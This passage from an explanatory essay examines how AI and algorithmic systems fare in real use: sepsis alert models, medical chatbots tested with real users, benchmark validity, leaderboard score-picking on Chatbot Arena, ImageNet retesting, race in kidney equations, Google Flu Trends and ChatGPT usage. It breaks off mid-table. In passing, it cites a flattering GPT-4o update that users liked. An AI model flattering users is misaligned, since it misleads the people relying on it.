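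Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because a model also has fewer test results to use before anyone suspects sepsis. Either way, the model doesn't give doctors the early warning they hoped for.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. An AUC can't rule out such benefits, because even a late alert might help if it prompted a nurse to check that the patient had received the antibiotics. To find out whether the alerts help, hospitals have to compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

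The official onset of sepsis may be the wrong thing for a model to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained on. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly, four hours ahead, would still give its warning three hours after the average time clinicians would have started treatment.

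The number of alerts can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

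### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare them, the team set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

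| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version also kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before staff showed any suspicion of sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. So Epic seems to have fixed much of the leakage.

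A hospital can't tell from a good AUC how many alerts will be right. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Staff who want to know who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

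The new results may also somewhat overstate how well the model works. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated was counted as not having it. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably not large, since the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new version arrived. On Epic's advice, the team excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving and before they had a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model gives no reliable warning for them.

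In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Medical chatbots with real users

The sepsis studies compared scores with records. In a University of Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that this kind of test misses most of what can go wrong when patients use a chatbot (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

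Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK, gave each one or two scenarios, and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

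When the models got the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

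The conversations show where the information got lost:

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one when talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models lost about 26 percentage points, on average, because they had to learn about the case from a layperson. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information that a doctor would have asked for. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

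The users then lost at least another 34 points by leaving the right condition out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Two things limit the comparison with models working alone. The models got a complete description written by doctors, which no patient can supply, and the participants were acting. Someone who really has the worst headache of their life may describe it better, or may be too frightened to type. But these objections don't apply to the comparison with the control group, who had the same scenarios and were acting too.

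Bean and colleagues cite a study that found a similar result among professionals. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these failures. For one, they took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

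The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient and chatted with the assistant. These simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their performance in a scenario only weakly predicted whether people chose the right action, and did not predict whether people named a relevant condition.

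The simulated patients were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten attempts at choosing an action were either all right or all wrong. Real people forget a symptom, ask whether it could just be stress, or hold something back to test the chatbot. A language model that has just read the whole scenario probably passes on most of it, which would remove the problem the test was meant to detect.

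The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that it did.

Recent tests of newer systems mostly leave people out again. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In some cases where the patient's breathing was about to fail, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if the description included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues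 that such failure rates partly depend on how a test asks its questions, so ChatGPT Health might do better or worse in an ordinary conversation.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 answered patients' questions about breathing problems better than the other two models. But all three made some major safety errors, and the study concludes that its results don't establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

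### What language-model benchmarks measure

Medical exams are an extreme case of a common problem. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts check the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 39% took at least part of their material from whatever was easy to get, which can subtly bias a test. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at harder arithmetic.

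Only 16% of the benchmarks used error margins or statistical tests to compare models. If two models get 82% and 80% on 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

Experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them reviewed separately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the shortage of realistic tasks is too large for this disagreement to explain.

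### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seems to avoid many of these problems. Anyone can type in a question, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The scores are on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52% of the time.

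In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Picking the best of several scores inflates it, even if all the versions are equally good. For normally distributed scores, the expected advantage depends on the number of versions and on the standard deviation of their scores:

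| Versions tested | Advantage of the best over the average | If the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 3 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 8 | 100 |
| 50 | 2.25 standard deviations | 11 | 146 |

The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their simulation, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and add that this fades as new votes come in.

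The two estimates measure different things. After 3,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points, and new votes remove that luck. But voters can also really prefer one of a company's versions to the others, and that advantage lasts. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies find their best model. It still favours a company with 27 attempts over a rival with one, and "best" here means most popular with the site's voters. Popularity does not guarantee good results in use, since the flattering GPT-4o update was also popular with users.

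Singh and colleagues also tried this on LMArena itself. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two such scores benefits from that error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

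Access to the site's data was also uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 30%. To test how much this data helps, the team trained a small model on different mixtures and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. But its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, went from 66.5% to 65.9%, so it had become better at the Arena's questions without improving in general. LMArena points out that the test used fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the live site could be different.

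LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every company. It promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions. It also promised that if a company tested more than 10, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply had ignored the picking of the highest score.

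### A new test set for ImageNet

A benchmark's rankings can still be useful after years of competition, and the best evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet, the image collection mentioned earlier. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photos from the same website and period and giving the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. They then used the new pictures to retest models that researchers had been improving on the old ones for almost a decade.

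| Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which wiped out about five years of progress, but the order hardly changed. A simple formula fits the results well:

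new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one percentage point. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, though they should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test pictures. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. So a small, unintended difference in how people selected pictures reduced accuracy by as much as five years of research had improved it.

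Models keep their ranking after a change like this if their scores all fall by about the same amount. If model A scores 90% in the test and model B 86%, A stays ahead in use unless its score falls at least 4 points more than B's. It is reasonable to expect A to stay ahead if the task stays the same, nobody has tailored one of the models to the test, and the lead is larger than the margin of error. PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet was too small to rely on.

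The ImageNet retest used new pictures for the same task. The Oxford trial changed the task as well. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but when it talked to users, it mentioned a relevant condition less often than Command R+ did. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to choose a medical chatbot by its score without users. On Chatbot Arena, some companies had much more opportunity than others to adapt their models to the test.

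Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. A hospital deciding how many nurses it needs to answer sepsis alerts has to know how many alerts the model will raise among its own patients and how many of them will be right, and it can't work out either number from the model's rank.

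## What happens when knowledge or society changes after a system is built?

A system can become unfair after it has been tested. In one of Friedman and Nissenbaum's cases from 1996, the program that assigns new American doctors to hospitals became unfair when more women began to study medicine.

### Couples in the residency match

American medical graduates start work as residents, junior doctors who train in a hospital. In the 1940s, hospitals competed for them with ever earlier offers, until students were signing contracts two years before the job began. A central clearinghouse replaced this scramble in the early 1950s. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, describe the method behind it, called deferred acceptance. Applicants and hospitals rank each other after interviews, and in one version the program then works like this:

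1. Each applicant applies to the first hospital on their list.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next hospital on their list, which may drop someone it was keeping to make room for them.
4. When nobody has any applications left to make, the provisional places become final.

The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. An applicant who prefers some hospital to their final job must already have applied there and been rejected, so that hospital has filled its places with applicants it prefers.

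This proof assumes that applicants care only about their own job, which was reasonable when almost all of them were men. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8% of American medical graduates in 1967–68, 21% ten years later and 49% by 2008–09. More graduates were now married to each other and wanted two jobs in the same city.

At first, couples in the match named a "leading member". The program placed that person first and then looked for a job nearby for the partner. The economist Alvin Roth gave the example of a couple whose first choice is two particular jobs in Boston and whose second choice is two particular jobs in New York. The leading member gets the Boston job they wanted, but the partner's goes to someone else, so the partner ends up in a poor job nearby. The couple would rather have the two New York jobs, and both hospitals there might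 have preferred the couple to the people they got. But the program never tries New York, because the leading member already has their first choice.

Many couples began looking for jobs outside the match in the 1970s. Since 1983, couples have been able to rank pairs of jobs, so a couple could list two jobs in New York above a good and a bad one in Boston. Roth and Peranson's new algorithm, first used in 1998, also works with pairs. In a similar match for psychologists, couples ranked 81 pairs on average, while single applicants ranked about eight jobs.

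Even this repair can't guarantee a stable result. Suppose City Hospital and Lake Hospital have one place each. Ann and Ben are a couple who will accept only Ann at City and Ben at Lake. Cal, who is single, prefers City but would take Lake. City prefers Ann to Cal, and Lake prefers Cal to Ben.

- If Ann and Ben get the jobs, Lake would rather have Cal, who has no job. Cal replaces Ben, and Ann leaves too.
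- City now has a vacancy, so Cal moves there.
- Lake is now empty and City prefers Ann to Cal, so Ann and Ben come back, and the cycle starts again.

In larger markets, it can be hard to work out whether a stable matching exists. Kojima and colleagues prove that one very probably does if the market is large, there are few couples and applicants' lists are short. They also simulated markets with at least 2,000 places, where the number of couples was the square root of the number of places (about 45 couples for 2,000 places). A stable matching existed in at least 96% of these simulations.

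The doctors' match has more couples than that. They made up 4.4% of applicants on average from 1992 to 2009. Among 20,000 applicants, that would be 440 couples, about three times the square root of the number of applicants. Results from real data are more reassuring. Roth and Peranson tried several algorithms on the preferences that doctors and hospitals submitted from 1993 to 1995, and every one found a stable matching.

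### Why old data can't correct for concept drift

The applicants changed in the match, whereas in concept drift P(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different answer. Importance weighting can't correct for this because it gives every record with the same input the same weight.

Say the clinic's old files contain 200 kitchen workers with a cough, of whom 190 had a cold and 10 had flu. With a weight of w on each record, the share of colds is

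190w / (190w + 10w) = 95%

whatever w is. A large weight makes the symptom checker try harder to get kitchen workers right, but "right" still means what it did before the new infection arrived.

Weighting by diagnosis can help in one case, when a disease becomes more common but looks the same as before. If this happens with flu, the clinic can count each flu record ten times, which raises flu's share of the records from 5% to 34%. Adjusting for the mix of diseases improved the Google skin model described earlier in the same way. But the old files contain no cases of the new infection to weight, so the clinic needs records from newly diagnosed patients.

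It may not notice that it needs them, since the checker could receive as many reports of coughs from as many kitchen workers as before. A change in the inputs doesn't prove concept drift either. The jump in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived could have come partly from sicker patients whom the model scored correctly. The right answer can also change by decision, as when Parliament amends a law, such as the British Nationality Act, that has been encoded in a program.

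### Race in the kidney equation

Sometimes the relationship between x and y stays the same, but people change their minds about how a system should estimate it. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the body, so doctors usually estimate GFR from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood.

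In 1999, researchers added a multiplier for Black patients to a widely used equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function. Some studies had found more creatinine in Black participants' blood at the same measured GFR, and a common explanation was that Black people had more muscle. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes the studies as having few Black patients and the muscle theory as false. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the multiplier as 1.210 in the 1999 equation and 1.159 in its 2009 successor.

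For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

In 2021, researchers refitted it without race:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

American patients generally qualify for the transplant list once their GFR falls below 20. These are the estimates for a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.7:

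| Equation | Estimated GFR | Below 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if his records say he is Black | 20.7 | no |
| 2009, if they don't | 17.9 | yes |
| 2021 | 19.1 | yes |

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) estimated the delay from the records of 1,616 Black Americans with kidney disease. During the study, the estimated filtration rate fell below 20 for 462 of them when calculated using the 2009 equation with the multiplier, and for 589 without it. The median time to reach that threshold was 1.9 years longer with the multiplier (13.9 years, compared with 12.0). These are recalculations, so they show when patients would have qualified, not when a doctor would have referred them.

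### The dispute over accuracy

Removing race did not remove the difference in errors between groups. The 2021 equation's developers tested it on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. These are the median errors:

| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
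| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation was therefore about as far off for Black people as the new one, but in the opposite direction, and it was more accurate for everyone else. The gap between the groups grew from 3.2 with the old equation to 7.6 with the new one.

This is a serious objection if the aim is the most accurate estimate on average. But the test mostly covered people with healthier kidneys than those who need a transplant. Among 311 Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, Zelnick and colleagues found that the 2009 equation's estimates were on average 3.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.7 too low without it. A fixed multiplier also raises the estimate by the same percentage for everyone recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry or build, and staff sometimes decided which race to record.

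Which error does more harm depends on the decision. An estimate that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low can reduce a cancer patient's dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. When the multiplier was dropped from the 2009 equation, 61% to 163% more patients would be refused a drug or have their dose adjusted, depending on the drug. The 2021 equation should have a smaller effect, since its estimates for Black patients are higher than those of the 2009 equation without the multiplier.

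In Britain, *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* reports that the 2021 equation's estimates were 7.6 too low for Black patients and 7.5 too high for South Asian patients, which might delay South Asian patients' treatment. In a larger English study of 1,167 people, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the 2009 equation's estimates and 88.0% of the 2021 equation's were within 30% of the measured value. Only 60 participants were Black and 66 South Asian, too few to settle which equation suits these groups best.

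The federation of European laboratories, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation but without a separate value for Black patients, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. In the developers' test, that version had the largest error for Black people.

A better measurement could make much of this argument unnecessary. Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled earlier studies and found that equations using cystatin C alone had an average error of about 0.5 for Black people and 0.1 for others. When the English study used both creatinine and cystatin C, 94.9% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value.

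Cystatin C has drawbacks too. In Zelnick and colleagues' patients, the cystatin C equation gave estimates 5.6 too high and would not have got them onto the list any sooner. Laboratory calibration might explain some of the overestimate. When Lamb and colleagues corrected their laboratory's readings, the share of cystatin C estimates within 30% rose from 72.5% to 89.5%. The test also costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine.

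### Giving back the waiting time

A new equation helps future patients but doesn't restore the waiting time that others have already lost, which counts towards a patient's priority for a kidney. OPTN, the US transplant network, has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since 27 July 2022. A second policy, which OPTN (2023) dates to 5 January 2023, required hospitals to search their waiting lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier and to request the missing time for them. OPTN (2024) adds that every hospital had to confirm by 3 January 2024 that it had done so and had notified its patients.

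By June 2025, 21,119 people had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. Of them, 7,484 had since received a transplant. After the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a margin of error of about 1.8. The rate then declined slowly, at the same pace as the rate for everyone else.

Moving some candidates up a list moves others down, but the study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates. The total number of transplants was growing, which may have reduced the effect on them. Since only Black candidates' rate rose sharply, the policy is a much more likely cause of the increase than a general improvement in transplant care.

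Many Black candidates still received no correction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three got one, although HCPLive's figures, 21,119 out of 56,344, give 37%. Some of the rest had never lost any waiting time, for example because nobody diagnosed their kidney disease until their kidneys failed. Others had no proof of lost time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom 109 got time back, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died.

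The test results might be many years old and in another hospital's files. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the national study, suspects that some transplant centres had more staff to search for them than others. If so, the correction favoured patients at better-funded hospitals.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known case of a system whose predictions stopped being accurate. It estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, one or two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that figure. Google had compared 50 million common searches with past CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best.

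According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google recalibrated it, but in the 2012–13 season it put the peak three weeks late and at one point predicted more than twice the CDC's figure. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

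One explanation is that people searched differently. *Social media*, a review of outbreak tracking, attributes the overestimates to news coverage that made healthy people search for flu, and to other illnesses with similar symptoms. Later evidence shows that news can have this effect. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that flu searches surged along with COVID-19 searches and news, with no matching peak in flu-like illness.

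But a media panic in one winter can't explain two years of overestimates, and the model hadn't made such errors during earlier flu scares. The other explanation is that Google had changed its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that the engine was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who looked up a cough might now click on a suggestion about flu.

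Suppose there used to be 100 doctor visits for every 1,000 flu searches. If search suggestions double the searches while the visits stay the same, the model predicts 200 visits. The same number of searches now corresponds to fewer visits, because another part of the company has changed how people search.

The timing fits this explanation, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors, which also fits. This evidence isn't proof, because Google never published the 45 searches, and outsiders couldn't rerun the model without the suggestions. News and software could also both have contributed to the errors, if worried people clicked on more suggestions.

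Google's flu model was partly flawed from the start. Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so many terms would match by chance or because they also peak in winter. It had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand. A model that partly detects winter will fail in a pandemic that begins in spring, even if people's search habits haven't changed.

Using the CDC's figures, even with their delay, would have prevented much of the error. A simple forecast from those figures alone had an average error 36% lower than Google's, and a forecast that combined them with Google's estimates had an average error 52% lower. Google's errors affected the whole country rather than a particular group, so this was concept drift without emergent bias in the 1996 sense.

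### Knowledge cutoffs in language models

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Unless it can look things up, it will keep naming the same health minister long after that minister has resigned.

A language model can also be wrong about changes shortly before its training cutoff. Suppose one minister served for eight years and a successor took over three months before the cutoff. If ten texts a month name the current minister, the training data contain 960 texts with the old name and 30 with the new one. A model that only followed these frequencies would give the old name 97% of the time. Real models can also use dates and context, but their training data still contain the least text about the newest facts.

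Outdated medical advice can persist for the same reason. Textbooks and papers recommended the race multiplier for two decades, and a 2015 textbook contains no sign that doctors would later abandon it. A chatbot that learned from such texts could still give a doctor the old equation.

Terms for groups of people change too. In 2010, the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws, but older court rulings and medical papers still contain the old term. A model that summarises them may repeat it, though the people it describes now find it insulting. Developers can correct well-known cases like this one in later training, but they are more likely to miss a recent change or one that matters mainly to a small group.

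Web search gives a model access to newer facts, but the model may not search if the old answer seems certain, and if it does, it may find an old page that still ranks highly. Search is less likely to help with terms for groups of people, because someone who asks for a letter to parents about a school programme hasn't asked which terms are current.

An overall score can make search look less useful than it is. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answers to 50 of them have changed since the model's training cutoff. A model that gets 90% of the unchanged questions right and 10% of the changed ones scores 86%. If search raises its accuracy on the changed questions to 90%, the overall score rises by only four points. A test of whether a model is up to date therefore has to report results on the changed questions separately, with and without search.

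## What happens when the users are not the ones the designers expected?

From its first day, a program can also have users its designers did not expect, without any change in knowledge or society. Another of Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 cases is a program that applies the British Nationality Act 1981, the law on who is a British citizen.

### The British Nationality Act program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a program that encodes about 50 of the act's 73 pages as some 500 rules. Under one rule, a person is British if they were born in the UK after the act took effect and a parent was British or settled there at the time. The program works backwards from a question such as "Is Peter a British citizen?" and prompts the user for each fact it needs.

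Some of these facts, such as Peter's date of birth, are easy to supply. But in the paper's sample session, the program asks whether Peter's father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 on 31 December 1982. The paper lists a question of this kind as one for an expert. A user who doesn't know and types "no" rules out one of Peter's routes to citizenship.

Friedman and Nissenbaum thought the likely users were immigration advisers and lay people, who could not answer such questions and would get no hint of other laws that might help an applicant. The program mostly treats whatever it can't prove as false. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is safe only if the rules cover every way of becoming a citizen, and that finding every relevant legal provision is notoriously hard. A lawyer would understand that a "no" from the program means "not under these rules", but an applicant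 might take it as final and give up.

The program also could not take in new court rulings. The team had chosen the act partly because it had no case law yet in the summer of 1983. A programmer would have had to rewrite the rules to reflect later rulings, and it turned out to be largely a matter of luck whether even a minor change was easy.

Friedman and Nissenbaum describe the program as written among experts in immigration law, but according to the original paper, a student, Fariba Sadri, translated the act in July and August 1983 "without any expert legal assistance". This weakens their explanation but not their criticism, because an applicant would find the question about the right of abode just as hard whoever wrote the program.

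Sergot and colleagues also say they never intended to make "a fully functional system" and had tried the program on only a limited number of cases. Friedman and Nissenbaum still assessed it by what would happen if advisers relied on it. This is a fair test of the design but less fair to the designers, who had demonstrated the program to Home Office officials and had not offered it to applicants.

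### Different expertise and different values

Friedman and Nissenbaum's simplest example of mismatched expertise is a cash machine with written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people can't read. The competitive learning games described earlier are an example of mismatched values.

The two problems need different remedies. Pictures or a recorded voice would let more people use the cash machine and would barely inconvenience those who can already use it. But pupils who dislike competing already understand the game, so clearer instructions won't help them. They need a different game, which might suit the competitive pupils less.

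### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a related mistake called the portability trap. Someone uses a solution designed for one social setting in another, where it misleads people or does harm. Programmers fall into it easily because they learn to value code that works anywhere.

Equalising false negative rates between groups may be the right goal for software that screens job applications, since a false negative ends someone's chances and a false positive only means an extra interview for the employer. But if the same software is used to predict which defendants are dangerous, a false positive can keep someone in jail, and the software does nothing to equalise false positive rates. Even two courts may differ too much to use the same system.

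Importance weighting can't correct for much of what differs between settings, because it treats a new setting as a change in the data, P(x, y), and many of the differences aren't in the data. A developer may guarantee that a risk score treats groups equally at a certain threshold, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. Selbst and colleagues compare this to generators and light bulbs that French engineers designed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

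They conclude that moving a system to a new setting will almost always undo its fairness. This claim seems too strong for a tool such as a speech recogniser, which could be equally accurate for everyone in both a courtroom and a shop. It is more convincing for systems that judge or advise people. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case, because its maker offers the same product for nearly every setting.

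### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about a million messages without anyone reading them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, around 10% of the world's adults. Early on, about 80% of users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 48% did. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

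Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the total, or about 50 million of the 2.6 billion messages people were sending each day. The study left out anyone who gave an age under 18, people who weren't logged in and conversations that users had deleted. It therefore doesn't measure children's use, and it may undercount the most private conversations.

The uses of ChatGPT have kept changing. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, uses OpenAI's newer data to report that practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1% of requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of the messages.

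Broad categories like "practical advice" hide differences in what people ask about in different countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found many questions about health in India and Brazil and about religion in Nigeria and Pakistan, which OpenAI's categories don't separate. The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or views grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country, and the growth also appeared within individual users. The participants all did paid online piecework, so they don't represent their countries.

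The evidence on children is thinner. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post that draws on an NPR report. More than half used chatbots, and two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

### Users in distress

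In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with older models on deliberately difficult conversations. The third column of this table applies the company's percentages to 700 million users:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 |
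|---|---|---|---|---|
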